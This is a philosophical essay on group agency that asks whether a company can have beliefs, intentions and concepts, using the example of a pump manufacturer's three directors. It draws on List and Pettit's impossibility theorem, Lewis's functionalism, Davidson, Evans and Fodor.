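Gilbert says the same about intention. If two people set out on a joint task with an agreed end point and each privately loses the will to go on, she thinks they still jointly intend to finish until they make the change known. Roelofs, in *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, finds this appealing but disagrees, because he thinks what survives is mainly their obligation to keep their promises. That seems right about two people, but a company may keep more than an obligation. If all the directors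 privately turned against the closure in January and said nothing, managers would go on emptying the plant, so the plan would still function as an intention. It would do so because of the company's procedures, and the directors' obligations to one another would explain very little.

Roelofs also discusses a worry, which he credits to K. Brad Wray among others, that what Gilbert calls joint beliefs aren't beliefs. To accept a proposition is to treat it as true for some purpose, as a barrister does with her client's innocence. People can decide, with some goal in mind, to accept that orders will fall, but they can't decide to believe it. Since people enter joint commitments voluntarily, the commitments look more like acceptance than belief.

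Roelofs proposes that people jointly believe something if each of them believes it and they are disposed to form joint intentions based on it. Five soldiers might each discover the same weak spot in an enemy bunker, where a few attackers together could get in. If their communications are down and none knows that the others know, none will attack, and they don't jointly believe in the weak spot in any sense that explains what they do. To act together, people must be able and willing to share what they think, settle on compatible plans and bear their share of the burden. But Roelofs offers this account for groups that may have no hierarchy or institutional rules. He contrasts them with groups that meet the full conditions for agency and can have beliefs that few or none of their members hold.

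Kirk Ludwig objects that the joint commitment account doesn't fit large organisations, because it requires common knowledge that their members lack. The pump manufacturer's receptionist may never have heard of the forecast. Most of the staff don't know one another, let alone what everyone else is ready to commit to. Common knowledge among the 100,000 employees of a multinational is unrealistic.

Gilbert's defender could appeal to a more general commitment and say that all employees accept, by taking the job, that the board's decisions count as the company's, and that they all know this about each other. The receptionist would then take part in the company's belief without knowing what it is. This helps, but a temporary worker who wants the wages and has never thought about the board doesn't seem to have joined in believing anything. Counting only the three or four people at the top as parties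 to the commitment would restore the common knowledge. But the belief would then be theirs, and showing that it was the company's would take further argument.

### Three directors and one plant

Suppose the pump manufacturer has three directors, Ahmed, Berg and Clarke. They agree that the company should close the northern plant if and only if three things are true: orders will fall, the southern plant can fill the remaining orders, and the closure will save more than it costs. They disagree about which of these are true.

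| | Orders will fall | The south can cope | Closure saves money | Close the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | no | yes | yes | no |
| Berg | yes | no | yes | no |
| Clarke | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Every director is consistent, since each rejects one premise and therefore rejects the closure. Yet each premise passes by two votes to one. List and Pettit's *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) uses the same pattern in an example about employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Legal scholars had already found a milder case, in which three judges decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. A majority finds that there was a valid contract, a different majority finds that the defendant broke it, and only one judge finds him liable.

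Whether the pump manufacturer closes the plant now depends on what its directors vote on. If they vote directly on the conclusion, the plant stays open by three votes to none. If they vote on the premises and let the results settle the conclusion, the plant closes. The company could then give the union a good argument for the closure. A majority of the directors accepted each step of that argument, although none accepted its conclusion.

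The table raises a problem for the summative account. If the company believes whatever most of its directors believe, it believes all three premises, believes that they would justify the closure, and believes that the plant should stay open. This combination of beliefs is irrational, and no director holds it.

Organisations can't always avoid the problem by voting only on the conclusion, because they settle questions at different times and keep records. List and Pettit imagine a political party that announces in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will raise defence spending, each time by majority vote. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier announcements bear on the answer. Likewise, if the pump manufacturer's directors had settled the three premises at three separate meetings, the company would already be committed to a case for closing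 the plant by the fourth. The directors could then close it or reverse one of their earlier decisions.

### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit prove that the problem also arises under rules other than majority voting. They consider any rule that combines every member's judgements on a set of connected propositions into one set of judgements for the group. Each judgement is a yes or no, with no degrees of confidence. The group must have at least two members, and the propositions must include at least two independent ones, their conjunction and its negation.

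Each member's judgements are rational in that they are complete, consistent and deductively closed, and the group's should be too. Judgements are complete if, for each proposition, they include either it or its negation. They are consistent if they never include both, and deductively closed if they include every proposition under consideration that follows from the others they include. The rule itself should also satisfy three conditions.

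- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rational judgements that members might hold. It can't depend on the directors' happening to agree.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which view. If Ahmed and Berg swapped all their judgements, the company's judgements would stay the same.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition. If exactly the same members accept two propositions, the group must treat the two alike.

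The theorem is that no rule can satisfy these three conditions and always give the group complete, consistent and deductively closed judgements.

The court example shows why, at least for three people. Two judges accept that there was a valid contract, two accept that the defendant broke it, and two accept that he isn't liable. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters matters, and each proposition has two, so the court must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it holds that there was a contract and that he broke it but isn't liable, which contradicts the legal doctrine. If it rejects them, completeness forces it to hold that there was no contract and that he didn't break one but is liable, which also contradicts the doctrine.

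So to be rational, a group has to give up at least one of these conditions. A company can drop anonymity by letting the chair decide. It can drop universal domain in practice if discussion brings the directors' views close enough together. List has shown that majority voting gives consistent judgements if we can line the members up so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it stands on one side and everyone who rejects it stands on the other. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the group adopts that person's judgements. We can't line up Ahmed, Berg and Clarke in this way, because each of the three is alone in rejecting some proposition and would have to stand at one of the two ends.

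The company could also drop completeness by requiring more than a bare majority. With *k* propositions to settle, the group's views will be consistent if it accepts only what more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members accept. The directors have four propositions, so more than three quarters of the board must agree, which means all three directors. They would then reject the closure but have no collective view about orders, the southern plant or the savings, which would leave the steel buyers with nothing to rely on.

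Finally, the company can drop systematicity by giving some propositions priority, as it does when it votes on the premises and derives the conclusion. List and Pettit think this works well whenever members can agree on what the premises are, but members may disagree. Berg, for example, could say that the board is surest that the plant should stay open, so one of the three premises must be wrong.

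### What the theorem proves about the company's mind

Realists about group agents take the voting paradox to show that an organisation's judgement on a question isn't a function of its members' judgements on that question. Another board might have three directors who all accept the other two premises but think that orders will hold up. Like Ahmed, Berg and Clarke, they all reject the closure. But a company that votes on premises will keep its plant open under this board and close it under Ahmed, Berg and Clarke. The directors' opinions about the closure are the same in both cases, so those opinions can't settle the company's judgement about it.

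This is a good argument against the summative account, but it gives less support to the idea of a separate mind than people sometimes suppose. The company's answer to a question can differ from the directors' answers to the same question. Even so, the directors' judgements on all the propositions, together with the voting rule, settle everything the company judges. List and Pettit accept this, and in *Group Agency* they deny that a group agent is anything mysterious over and above its organised members.

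The answer also depends on which way out of the theorem a company takes. If the chair decides, the company's judgements are the chair's. If the directors' views line up along a single spectrum, its judgements are those of the director in the middle. Even the high threshold leaves at least one member who agrees with everything the group accepts, because if fewer than one in *k* members dissents from each of at most *k* propositions, the dissenters can't make up the whole group. Of these ways out, only giving some propositions priority can leave a company with a set of judgements that nobody in it holds. How often real boards work like that is an empirical question.

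Besides, many procedures give results that don't depend only on people's opinions about the result. The electoral college can make a candidate president with fewer popular votes than her opponent, and nobody concludes that it has a mind. In *How Should We Interpret Institutional Duty-Claims?*, Lammer-Heindel (2013) grants Peter French that people working under institutional roles and rules can reach a decision that none of them finds appealing. He still thinks that the stored information and written policies French treats as a company's beliefs and desires are inadequate substitutes for real ones. To answer him, a realist has to show that the procedure's output plays the functional role of a belief.

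### Acting as if

Ludwig describes the board differently. Ahmed thinks the plant should stay open, but he intends to abide by the result of the company's procedure, and so do Berg, Clarke and the managers. When the procedure favours closing, they all act at work as if the plant should close. What we call the company's belief is this policy, which people carry out. *Do corporations have minds of their own?* offers a deflationary account of how we talk about corporate agency, based on the status roles people occupy. Ludwig can fully accept the voting paradox, because it is no surprise that people agree to follow a rule and then get a result none of them likes.

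A policy of acting as if something were true can fall short of belief. Someone who handles every gun as if it were loaded doesn't believe that every gun is loaded. We can tell because she keeps to the policy whatever the evidence, and because she reveals her real opinion elsewhere, as when she lends an empty gun to a museum and tells the curator that it is empty.

Some corporate positions are like this. A company may insist in public that its product is safe, on its lawyers' advice, while quietly budgeting for compensation. The pump manufacturer's forecast seems different. The company uses it in buying steel, in hiring and in negotiating with its bank, and would drop it if orders recovered. No contrary company opinion shows up elsewhere. A functionalist can say that a policy that governs everything the company does and responds to evidence is a belief. Ludwig can reply that the real opinions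 behind the policy are Ahmed's, Berg's and Clarke's. By this stage the two sides agree about how the company works, but disagree about whether a system can be a believer when the people who run it have beliefs that differ from its official ones. The functional definition gives no reason to say that it can't.

Desire raises a similar problem. Michael Keeley, a management scholar, distinguishes goals *for* an organisation from goals *of* an organisation. The pump manufacturer's shareholders want it to pay dividends, the union wants it to keep jobs, and the mayor wants it to stay in the north. These are goals that people have for the company, which doesn't make them the company's own goals. The official target of keeping costs below revenue may also be only what the board wants for the company.

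A realist needs a goal that would keep guiding the company whatever anyone wanted for it. The cost target might qualify. Suppose the founder who set it has died, nobody now at the company cares about it, and each manager trims his budget because the accounting system flags overspending and his bonus depends on avoiding a flag. The company still brings its costs down when they rise. The target is no longer obviously anyone's goal for the company. If the company has any goals of its own, this looks like one. A sceptic may reply that it is still the founder's goal, and that the company keeps pursuing it after his death just as a thermostat keeps a room at twenty degrees after the person who set it has moved out. Whether that comparison hurts or helps the realist depends on whether a thermostat has goals, and Dennett thinks it has very simple ones.

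### Whether group attitudes explain anything

In *Against Group Cognitive States*, Rupert notes how easily we say that Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system, or that England wants to keep the pound, and asks whether such statements are literally true. His earlier paper *Minding one's cognitive systems* (2005) gives a reason for doubt. We should believe in group mental states if we need them to explain what groups do, and he thinks we probably don't, because the members' mental states already explain it. At the pump manufacturer, every step from the customers' news to a manager's call to a haulage firm involves somebody's thoughts or some physical object such as a document. Together, these steps explain why the machine tools moved, and there seems to be nothing left for a belief of the company's to explain. Rupert presents this as a challenge that later work might meet, not as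 proof that group minds are impossible.

The usual answer is that a complete list of steps can be a poor explanation. Under voting on premises, the plant would still have closed if different people had gathered the figures, or if Ahmed and Berg had swapped their votes on whether the southern plant could cope. "The company expected orders to fall and couldn't afford two plants" covers all these cases, and it is what the steel merchant needs to know to predict what the company will do next year under a new board. This shows that a description of the company as a whole can help explain what it does, but not quite that the description has to be a mental one. Rupert could accept that the company has a forecast and a plan that explain a good deal, and still ask what we add by calling them a belief and an intention.

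Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, replies to the view that group agents are fictions. Some who hold this view say that talk of group agency is a metaphor, like saying that lightning wants to reach the ground. A realist like Pettit answers with the conditions for agency that he and List set out. If a company represents its surroundings, pursues goals and acts on the two together, it is literally an agent, whereas lightning does none of these things.

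Others say that the agency really belongs to some individual or set of individuals, such as a spokesperson or a majority, and that we credit the group with it for convenience. The voting paradox is most useful to the realist against this view. If the company simply adopted the majority's view on each question, it would contradict itself over the northern plant. To be an agent that others can argue and make contracts with, the company must sometimes overrule the majority on one question to stay consistent with what it has said on others, and then it isn't speaking for any particular set of directors. This problem doesn't arise in a company under one all-powerful owner, so there the view may be close to the truth.

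The remaining opponents, like Rupert, say that our best theory of society could do without group agents. Pettit rejects this too and defends a strong form of realism. His case depends on whether treating the group as an agent improves our predictions and explanations.

In *Redundant Group Agency*, Lars Moen denies that we need to ascribe attitudes to the group itself, because he thinks List and Pettit overlook how members behave strategically towards one another. Suppose Ahmed wants the northern plant to stay open and knows that the board votes on premises. The plant will close if he votes honestly, but if he votes that the southern plant can't cope, although he thinks it can, that premise fails by two votes to one and the northern plant stays open. Berg and Clarke have similar opportunities. So a procedure meant to give the company a judgement of its own may produce the result the directors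 wanted, and to predict that result we need to know what each director wants and expects the others to do. Moen's *Groups as fictional agents* (2023) takes the case against List and Pettit's realism further.

This is a serious problem for a board of three people who know one another's minds, but less so where different people settle the premises. In the pump manufacturer as first described, the finance committee makes the forecast, and engineers might estimate what the southern plant can produce. Both groups have reputations to protect and may not know that the closure depends on their answers. Strategic voting also doesn't always make the company's views match its members'. After Ahmed's manoeuvre, the company's official view is that the southern plant can't cope, which two of its three directors don't believe. The minute was only a move in a vote if everyone ignores it, but it begins to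 function as a belief if the company relies on it next spring and spends two million pounds on machines for the southern plant.

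## Why ascribing one attitude commits us to ascribing many

If the pump manufacturer intends to close its northern plant by March, it must have other attitudes too. It must have beliefs about the plant, for example that it owns the plant and that the plant is still running. It must also believe that March hasn't come yet and that it can close the plant by then. To carry out the closure, it will also need beliefs about the means, such as that the union is entitled to ninety days' notice and that machine tools can travel by lorry.

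To have these beliefs, the company needs concepts. Nobody can believe that orders will fall without some idea of what an order is, and a company with no concept of closure couldn't distinguish closing a plant from selling it or shutting it temporarily. The company also needs a way to gather information, or it would never learn about its customers' budgets or find out whether the machine tools had reached the south. It needs memory, because the October resolution has to guide what people do in February. And it needs to draw inferences, or it couldn't work out the December deadline from the ninety days' notice.

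The company also needs some way of representing itself. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that the bag was in his own trolley. He had believed that some shopper was making a mess, but he only dealt with the bag once he believed that he was that shopper. Similarly, the pump manufacturer could have an accurate report on the least profitable pump maker in the region and do nothing about it until someone worked out that the report described their own firm.

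A supporting capacity is anything a bearer must have in order to hold an attitude at all. Holism about attitudes is the view that nothing can have one attitude without having many related ones. David Lewis, Donald Davidson and Gareth Evans each give a reason to accept something like holism, although they don't all require the same things of the company.

### Lewis's joint definition

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), Lewis set out his method of defining a whole family of mental states at once. A psychology with only three generalisations can illustrate how it works.

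1. A report that customers are cutting their budgets tends to cause the belief that orders will fall.
2. That belief and the desire to keep costs below revenue together tend to cause the intention to close a plant.
3. That intention and the belief that closure takes ninety days' notice together tend to cause the giving of notice.

Now replace the names of the four attitudes with variables: *b* for the belief about orders, *d* for the desire, *i* for the intention and *m* for the belief about notice. Let *R* stand for the report and *N* for the giving of notice. The result is a Ramsey sentence, after the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who invented the technique in the 1920s:

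∃*b* ∃*d* ∃*i* ∃*m* [ (*R* → *b*) & (*b* + *d* → *i*) & (*i* + *m* → *N*) ]

The symbol ∃*b* means "there is a state, *b*, such that", and likewise for the other three. The arrow means "tends to cause", the plus sign means "together with", and & means "and". As in the definition of pain, no mental words are left. (A strict functionalist would also have to describe *R* and *N* without mentioning what the documents mean.)

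If we write T(*b*, *d*, *i*, *m*) for everything inside the square brackets, we can define the intention. A company *c* intends to close a plant if and only if:

∃*b* ∃*d* ∃*i* ∃*m* [ T(*b*, *d*, *i*, *m*) & *c* is in *i* ]

Lewis also wanted the four states to be the only ones that fit the pattern, which the formula leaves out for simplicity.

Suppose we identify *i* with a document that makes the company's legal department send out notices, but nothing in the company plays the part of *b*, *d* or *m*. Then the whole sentence in the definition is false, so the document is not an intention. The definition requires the other states because what an attitude leads to depends on the bearer's other attitudes, as the example of the man who enjoys singing in the rain showed.

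A realistic psychology would contain hundreds of generalisations. According to Wadham's *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*, the functionalists David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson hold that part of a belief's role is to be caused by the right perceptions, so the definition already includes perception. They also hold that a state's role determines which belief it is. If they are right, the difference between believing that orders will fall and believing that steel prices will fall also lies in what each state is connected to, and the definition needs a variable for every proposition the company can believe.

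Functionalists have their own reason to want a long definition. An office email system with four linked settings could satisfy the tiny psychology above, but nobody thinks the system intends to close a plant. Adding generalisations makes it harder for something to fit the definition by accident.

However, Lewis's method requires the company to be in *i*, but only to be capable of being in the other three states. The company could lose the forecast in a fire and still intend to close the plant. So the definition shows that anything with one attitude must be organised so that it could have others, but not that it must have many at once.

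In a later paper, Lewis allowed that a madman could be in pain even if the pain only made him think about mathematics, because he would be in the state that plays the role of pain in people generally. Likewise, a very muddled company might have an intention that did almost nothing, but only if companies generally had states that fitted the whole pattern.

### Davidson and Mrs T

Davidson argues that a believer must have many beliefs. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he discusses a dog that chases a cat, loses sight of it, and barks up the wrong tree. People naturally say the dog believes the cat went up that tree. Davidson doubts that the dog could think of the tree *as a tree* unless it also believed many things about trees, such as that they grow, need water and can burn. He doesn't think there is a fixed list of required beliefs. But if the dog had no beliefs of this kind, we would have no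 reason to say its belief was about trees rather than tall brown things, or things that cats disappear into.

The same goes for the manufacturer's forecast. If the company had no beliefs about where orders come from, whether customers can cancel them, or what happens to its income when orders stop, a line in its files reading "orders down 15 per cent" could just as well be about military commands.

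Stephen Stich's book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983) contains the best-known illustration. Mrs T had known since her youth that President McKinley was assassinated, but she gradually lost her memory as she grew old. Near the end of her life, when people asked what had happened to McKinley, she still said that he had been assassinated, but she couldn't tell them whether he was dead or what an assassination was. Most people who hear the story conclude that she no longer believed that McKinley had been assassinated.

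Suppose that after several mergers, the line "northern plant to close by March" survives in a company's template and appears in every quarterly report. No department connects it with any lease, workforce or output figure, and nobody can find out which site was the northern one. Anyone who looks up the company's plans will still find the closure listed, but the company no longer intends to close a plant.

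The case of Mrs T doesn't show how many other beliefs a person needs in order to hold a given one. She lost thousands, and perhaps only a few of them mattered, such as the belief that people who have been assassinated are dead. There was also probably no particular day on which she stopped believing that McKinley had been assassinated.

Davidson was an interpretivist of a sort, so giving up functionalism for interpretivism doesn't remove the requirement to ascribe many attitudes. In his paper on Dennett, Stich notes that to treat something as an intentional system we have to ascribe to it "a substantial range of beliefs and desires", namely those that would be rational for it given its nature and history. But interpretivists can meet the requirement more easily. Dennett imagines two robots, Ruth and Sally, that behave just like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely model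 Mary's, while Sally runs on a quite different program. Dennett would ascribe the same beliefs to both. So an interpretivist must ascribe many attitudes to the pump manufacturer but doesn't have to find a separate state in the company for each one, whereas a functionalist who uses Lewis's definition needs something to fill every role.

### Evans's Generality Constraint

Gareth Evans proposed a further requirement, the Generality Constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). He held that if someone can think that a thing *a* has property F and that a thing *b* has property G, she must also be able to think that *b* has F and that *a* has G. He excluded combinations that make no sense, such as that Tuesday is made of steel. If the pump manufacturer can think that the northern plant is closing and that the southern plant is profitable, it must also be able to think that the southern plant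 is closing and that the northern plant is profitable.

Evans's reason is that a thought has parts. Someone who thinks that the northern plant is closing uses an ability to think about that plant and a separate understanding of what it is for something to close. Anyone with that understanding can apply it to other things she can think about.

The constraint concerns what a bearer can think, not what it believes, so the board could meet it without ever having considered closing the southern plant. Suppose, however, that the accounting software sends the message "close northern plant" whenever the plant's orders fall below fifty a month, and can't do anything else with the words. The software fails the constraint because it can't represent the southern plant closing or the northern plant making a profit. Its message is a single signal, like the click of a thermostat. The board could easily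 put the southern plant on its agenda instead, which shows that *somebody* in the boardroom has the ability Evans requires but doesn't settle whether the company has it.

### The burden argument

An opponent can accept everything so far and use it against the functionalist.

1. Whatever has an intention of its own has beliefs of its own.
2. Whatever has beliefs of its own has concepts of its own.
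3. Whatever has its own concepts of things in the world has its own perception of the world, or something like it.
4. Organisations have perception and concepts only through their members.
5. What an organisation has only through its members is not its own.
6. So organisations have no intentions of their own.

The argument is valid for intentions that concern the world, such as closing a plant. If the company has no perception of its own, it has no concepts of plants or orders, so it has no beliefs about them and can't intend to close anything. The work of Lewis, Davidson and Evans supports the first two premises. The third is plausible if "something like it" is broad enough. People blind from birth, for example, can have concepts of colours, but they perceive the world through other senses and can talk to people who see. The first three premises aren't specific to organisations, so someone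 could also apply them to a language model.

Critics of group agency usually defend only parts of this argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions*, which Seumas Miller revised in October 2025, lists John Searle, Kirk Ludwig and Miller among those who deny that collective entities are agents with mental states, but it doesn't contain the burden argument. Its section on institutions and agency discusses David Copp's version of the three directors' problem, in which an academic gets a permanent post if a committee votes on each criterion separately, but not if it votes only on the conclusion.

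Some philosophers see irreducibly collective reasoning in such a case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that critics, including Miller, reply that the reasoning is "carried out in the individual heads of each of the members" and is "apparently" individual. Like Ludwig, these critics see only people following a procedure to a result they may not like. An older version of the entry asserted, without attributing the view to anyone, that "there is no process of collective reasoning as such" in either procedure. The revised version instead attributes to the critics the weaker claim that it isn't clear that there is irreducibly collective reasoning.

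Even the bolder wording would support premise 4 only for reasoning, since it doesn't mention concepts or perception. It also leads to a more modest conclusion, much like Rupert's, that we don't need to suppose the committee reasoned in addition to its members, whereas the burden argument is meant to show that an organisation *couldn't* have an intention, because it lacks what intentions need.

Ludwig's work gives more general support to premise 4. He analyses "Germany intends to invade Poland" in terms of individual people's intentions. He also takes the US Supreme Court to be the group of all its past, present and future justices, and holds that what the court does at a given time is simply what its justices do then. Brian Epstein disagrees. He points out that some facts about Starbucks depend on facts about coffee, not people, and that when the Supreme Court issues an opinion, this depends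 on the Constitution as well as on the justices' votes. The older version of the Stanford entry answers that Epstein has shown only that the justices' own actions depend on other people, such as those who drafted the Constitution.

Premise 4 is probably false as it stands, because companies have machines as well as members. At the pump manufacturer, a sensor might count the finished pumps and a database might order steel while everyone is asleep. But the opponent can easily change "members" to "members and equipment" in both premises, so the objection doesn't help the functionalist much.

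Premise 5 matters more. Stoutland (2008) complains that philosophers approach social agency with an individualist bias. He observes that even those who deny that group intentions can be defined in terms of individual ones often ascribe group intentions to the members rather than to the group. He may be right about the bias, but that wouldn't make premise 5 false. The functionalist still needs to say what is wrong with it or reject one of the earlier steps.

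### Fodor's atomism

Jerry Fodor denies that a concept gets its content from other concepts or beliefs. On his view, which philosophers call atomism, a concept is about horses because of how it is linked to horses. The difficulty is that other things can trigger the concept too, such as a cow on a dark night. Fodor's solution, in *Psychosemantics* (1987), is that cows trigger it only because horses do, while horses would still trigger it even if cows didn't.

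Both orders and typing errors produce entries in the pump manufacturer's order book, but typing errors do so only because there is a practice of making entries when orders come in. On this account, the entries are therefore about orders, and would be even if the company had no beliefs about customers, money or cancellation.

Fodor also thinks holism has an absurd consequence. If the content of each belief depended on all of one's others, two people who disagreed about anything could never believe the same thing about anything else. The union and the company would not really disagree about whether orders will fall, because each would mean something different by "orders". An atomist can say that Mrs T's illness destroyed her belief about McKinley along with the rest of her beliefs, and that this doesn't show that the belief about McKinley consisted in its connections with the rest.

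Atomism would be a good answer to Davidson, but it does not refute premise 1, because it is a theory of what a state is about. The functionalist must also explain why the state is a belief and not, say, a wish, and Fodor himself explains this by the state's functional role. An entry about orders is a belief only if the company uses it as one, which requires desires, inferences and action.

A functionalist who follows Lewis can't use atomism to avoid ascribing other attitudes along with an intention. She argued that the plan is an intention because it fits into T(*b*, *d*, *i*, *m*), which mentions the other attitudes, so she can't then say that an intention doesn't need any. She could consistently combine Lewis's account of what makes something a belief with Fodor's account of what it is about. But the company would still need beliefs, desires and a way of acting on them, and its contact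 with the facts would matter even more, because nothing else would give its concepts their content. Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn also argued that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John, which is close to what Evans requires.

### A local cluster

A functionalist could accept that one attitude needs others but deny that it needs very many. Lewis gives her a way of doing this. He didn't think that every commonsense generalisation about the mind had to be true, and he suggested that a set of states could qualify if it fitted most of them. In the tiny psychology, we could require any two of the three. If we number the generalisations inside the brackets 1 to 3, T becomes:

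(1 & 2) or (1 & 3) or (2 & 3)

A company that formed the plan in the usual way but never gave notice would then satisfy the definition, because the first two generalisations would be true of it.

This leaves open which parts of the real role matter most. Wadham describes a test used by the philosopher Andy Clark, who argues that a notebook can hold some of its owner's beliefs. People who hear a list tend to remember the last items best. Clark imagines a Martian who doesn't show this effect but is otherwise psychologically like us. Surely the Martian can still remember things, so the effect isn't necessary for memory. By this test, the pump manufacturer doesn't need the quirks of human memory either.

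But the test takes away only one feature at a time, which is a weakness when it is applied to companies. A creature that can do without any one feature may not be able to do without fifty. Mrs T could have forgotten the year of the assassination, or the name of the assassin, and still have believed that it happened. The pump manufacturer would have to do without human sight and hearing, pain, hunger, embarrassment and a great deal else, all at once. Wadham makes a related objection, arguing that Clark's argument depends on an optional assumption about mental kinds and that the functionalists Clark relies on reject it.

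Fodor and Ernie Lepore raise a different problem in *Holism* (1992). Anyone who thinks that only some of a belief's connections give it its content needs a way to tell which ones do. The traditional way was to separate what is true by definition, such as that an order is a request for goods, from what merely happens to be true, such as that most orders arrive in spring. W. V. Quine argued that no clear line separates the two. If he is right, it is hard to limit the relevant connections to a local cluster without an arbitrary cut-off.

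The best answer is probably to let belief come in degrees. The company with the dead template has almost none of the relevant connections, the one with a working finance committee has many, and there are doubtful cases in between. This fits our reaction to Mrs T. But whether the company believes that orders will fall now depends on how we weigh the generalisations. Someone who gives most weight to planning and inference will say that it does, while someone who gives most weight to perception and feeling will disagree. The functionalist needs a reason for her weighting beyond the fact that it allows companies to have beliefs. And if she makes the cluster very small, the office email system will again qualify as a believer.

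### Attitudes confined to the business

Perhaps the company has many attitudes, but only about its own affairs, such as orders, plants, steel and the union, and none about football or the moon. This restriction isn't ad hoc, since everyone has no beliefs about some subjects. It also makes Evans's constraint easier to meet, because the constraint only requires the company to combine concepts it already has. Peter Carruthers would require even less, since he argues that honeybees have concepts although they can combine each one with only some of the others.

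Michael Bratman's recent account of institutions fits this reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman thinks of an organised institution as a web of social rules, including rules for settling on other rules and plans. A product of these procedures counts as the institution's intention if it works as intentions characteristically do. In his example, a firm called Medic Supply intends to supply medical goods to a customer because its procedures have produced a plan that works in this way. The procedures deal only with the firm's business, so we wouldn't expect its intentions to extend much beyond that.

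It is hard to say which beliefs fall within a company's business. To believe that the union may strike, the company needs a concept of a strike. According to Davidson, this requires further beliefs, perhaps that people stop work when they feel badly treated, that strikers lose their wages, and that they have rent to pay. These beliefs are not about pumps, so if the company has them, its attitudes extend well beyond its business. If it doesn't, it is unclear why its forecast is about a strike and not merely about weeks in which the plant will produce nothing.

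The functionalist could say that the company's concept of a strike is thinner than ours. But then the company and its union might not be disagreeing when one predicts a strike and the other denies there will be one, which is the consequence Fodor found absurd. It would also be misleading to say, as Baysan's argument about the weather agency suggests, that an organisation and a person can believe the same thing in the same sense. The concept of an order is a better case for the functionalist, because a company's dealings with orders are about as rich as anyone's. So if the company's attitudes are confined to its business, some ordinary descriptions of its beliefs will probably be accurate and others will credit it with more than it has.

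### Members as neurons

The functionalist can also ascribe all the required capacities to the company and reject premise 5. A woman sees a lorry only through her eyes and the cells of her visual cortex, but nobody concludes that she isn't the one who sees it. If the company's members realise its capacities as neurons realise ours, then the fact that it has them only through its members doesn't show that they aren't its own.

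Premise 5 isn't true in general. The pump manufacturer makes pumps, even though it does so only through its workers and machines. But some things, such as the workers' kidneys, belong only to the members. A functionalist can explain the difference by what each thing does in the company. The workers' skill contributes to the organised process that turns steel into pumps, whereas their kidneys do nothing for the company except keep its workers alive. So she should say that a concept belongs to the company if it guides the company's forecasts, purchases and plans in the way that a person's concepts guide hers. Her opponent needs a reason to treat concepts like kidneys rather than like the making of pumps.

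The obvious reason to doubt that a company has concepts of its own is that its members have concepts, whereas neurons don't. Neuroscientists can explain how someone understands the word "order" by describing cells that don't understand anything. But if we try to explain how a company understands it, we soon come to an analyst who already does. It then looks as if we have only found the analyst's concept and attributed it to the company.

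This would be a fair description of some companies. Suppose only one analyst knows what counts as an order, and when she retires nobody can read the order book. The concept was hers, and the company relied on it as a patient relies on a doctor's knowledge. But suppose instead that after she leaves, the sales manual, the accounting categories, her colleagues' habits and her successor's training keep everything going as before. Then no single person's understanding is essential, and the company has a stable pattern that does what a concept does. Individual people still have to understand orders for the pattern to continue, but functionalism gives no reason why that should matter, for much the same reason that Block's spaceships didn't matter.

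Even one person's concepts can depend on other people. Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but argued that he could still mean elms by "elm" because other people knew the difference. An opponent might reply that Putnam at least knew that elms were trees, whereas the company knows nothing when considered apart from all its members. But the same is true of Putnam when he is considered apart from all his neurons.

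Of the four replies, only this one leaves both Lewis's definition and the requirement of many attitudes unchanged, but it also requires the most work from the functionalist. She has to show that members do realise the company's capacities, not just that they could. For each capacity that the intention needs, including perception or a substitute for it, she has to identify something in the company that plays the role. Whether real organisations have such things is partly an empirical question. She also has to show that the capacities work together. If a company's sales department had all the information and its board had all the plans, but its departments never communicated, the company would contain everything on the list. It would still be wrong to say that it intended to close the plant because it believed that orders would fall.

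## Whether an organisation can have concepts, perceive, remember and act

A company can use a capacity without having it. When only one analyst at the pump manufacturer knew what counted as an order, the concept was hers, and the company relied on her for it. The company has a better claim to a capacity if a lasting arrangement of people, records and machines does the work regardless of who fills the posts, and if that work is more than what any one of those people does. Some of the capacities required for intention meet these conditions much more easily than others.

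### Group concepts and the length of a metre

Philosophers who defend group beliefs have said little about group concepts, although most theories hold that a believer must grasp the concepts that make up the belief. O'Madagain tries to fill this gap in *Can Groups have Concepts?*, using the example of a court of three judges that finds a defendant guilty of murder. He thinks the judges must know that they mean the same thing by "murder"; it isn't enough that their individual concepts happen to match. When people commit themselves to something as a group, each endorses it partly because the others do, and this makes sense only if each knows that the others are endorsing the same thing.

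He uses David Lewis's theory of convention to explain how they can know this. A regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the others do, and if all this is common knowledge. In language, the regularity is truthfulness and trust. The judges say "the defendant is guilty of murder" only if he is, and each believes it when another judge says it.

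Critics doubt that conventions could explain the meaning of a whole language. Mrs Malaprop, in Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, calls a guest "the very pineapple of politeness", and people understand her although they have no convention of using "pineapple" that way. English also has infinitely many sentences, but speakers' evidence about how others use them covers only a finite number. O'Madagain answers that neither problem affects group commitments. Mrs Malaprop doesn't realise that her audience uses the word differently, whereas people who commit themselves together have to know that they mean the same thing. A group also doesn't need an infinite language, since its convention could in principle cover a single sentence.

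This last concession weakens the case for group concepts. A court whose convention covered only "the defendant is guilty of murder" couldn't apply the concept of murder to the next defendant, so it would fail Evans's Generality Constraint. A defender of group concepts will need the richer language that O'Madagain also allows for, which has rules for combining the terms on a group's agenda.

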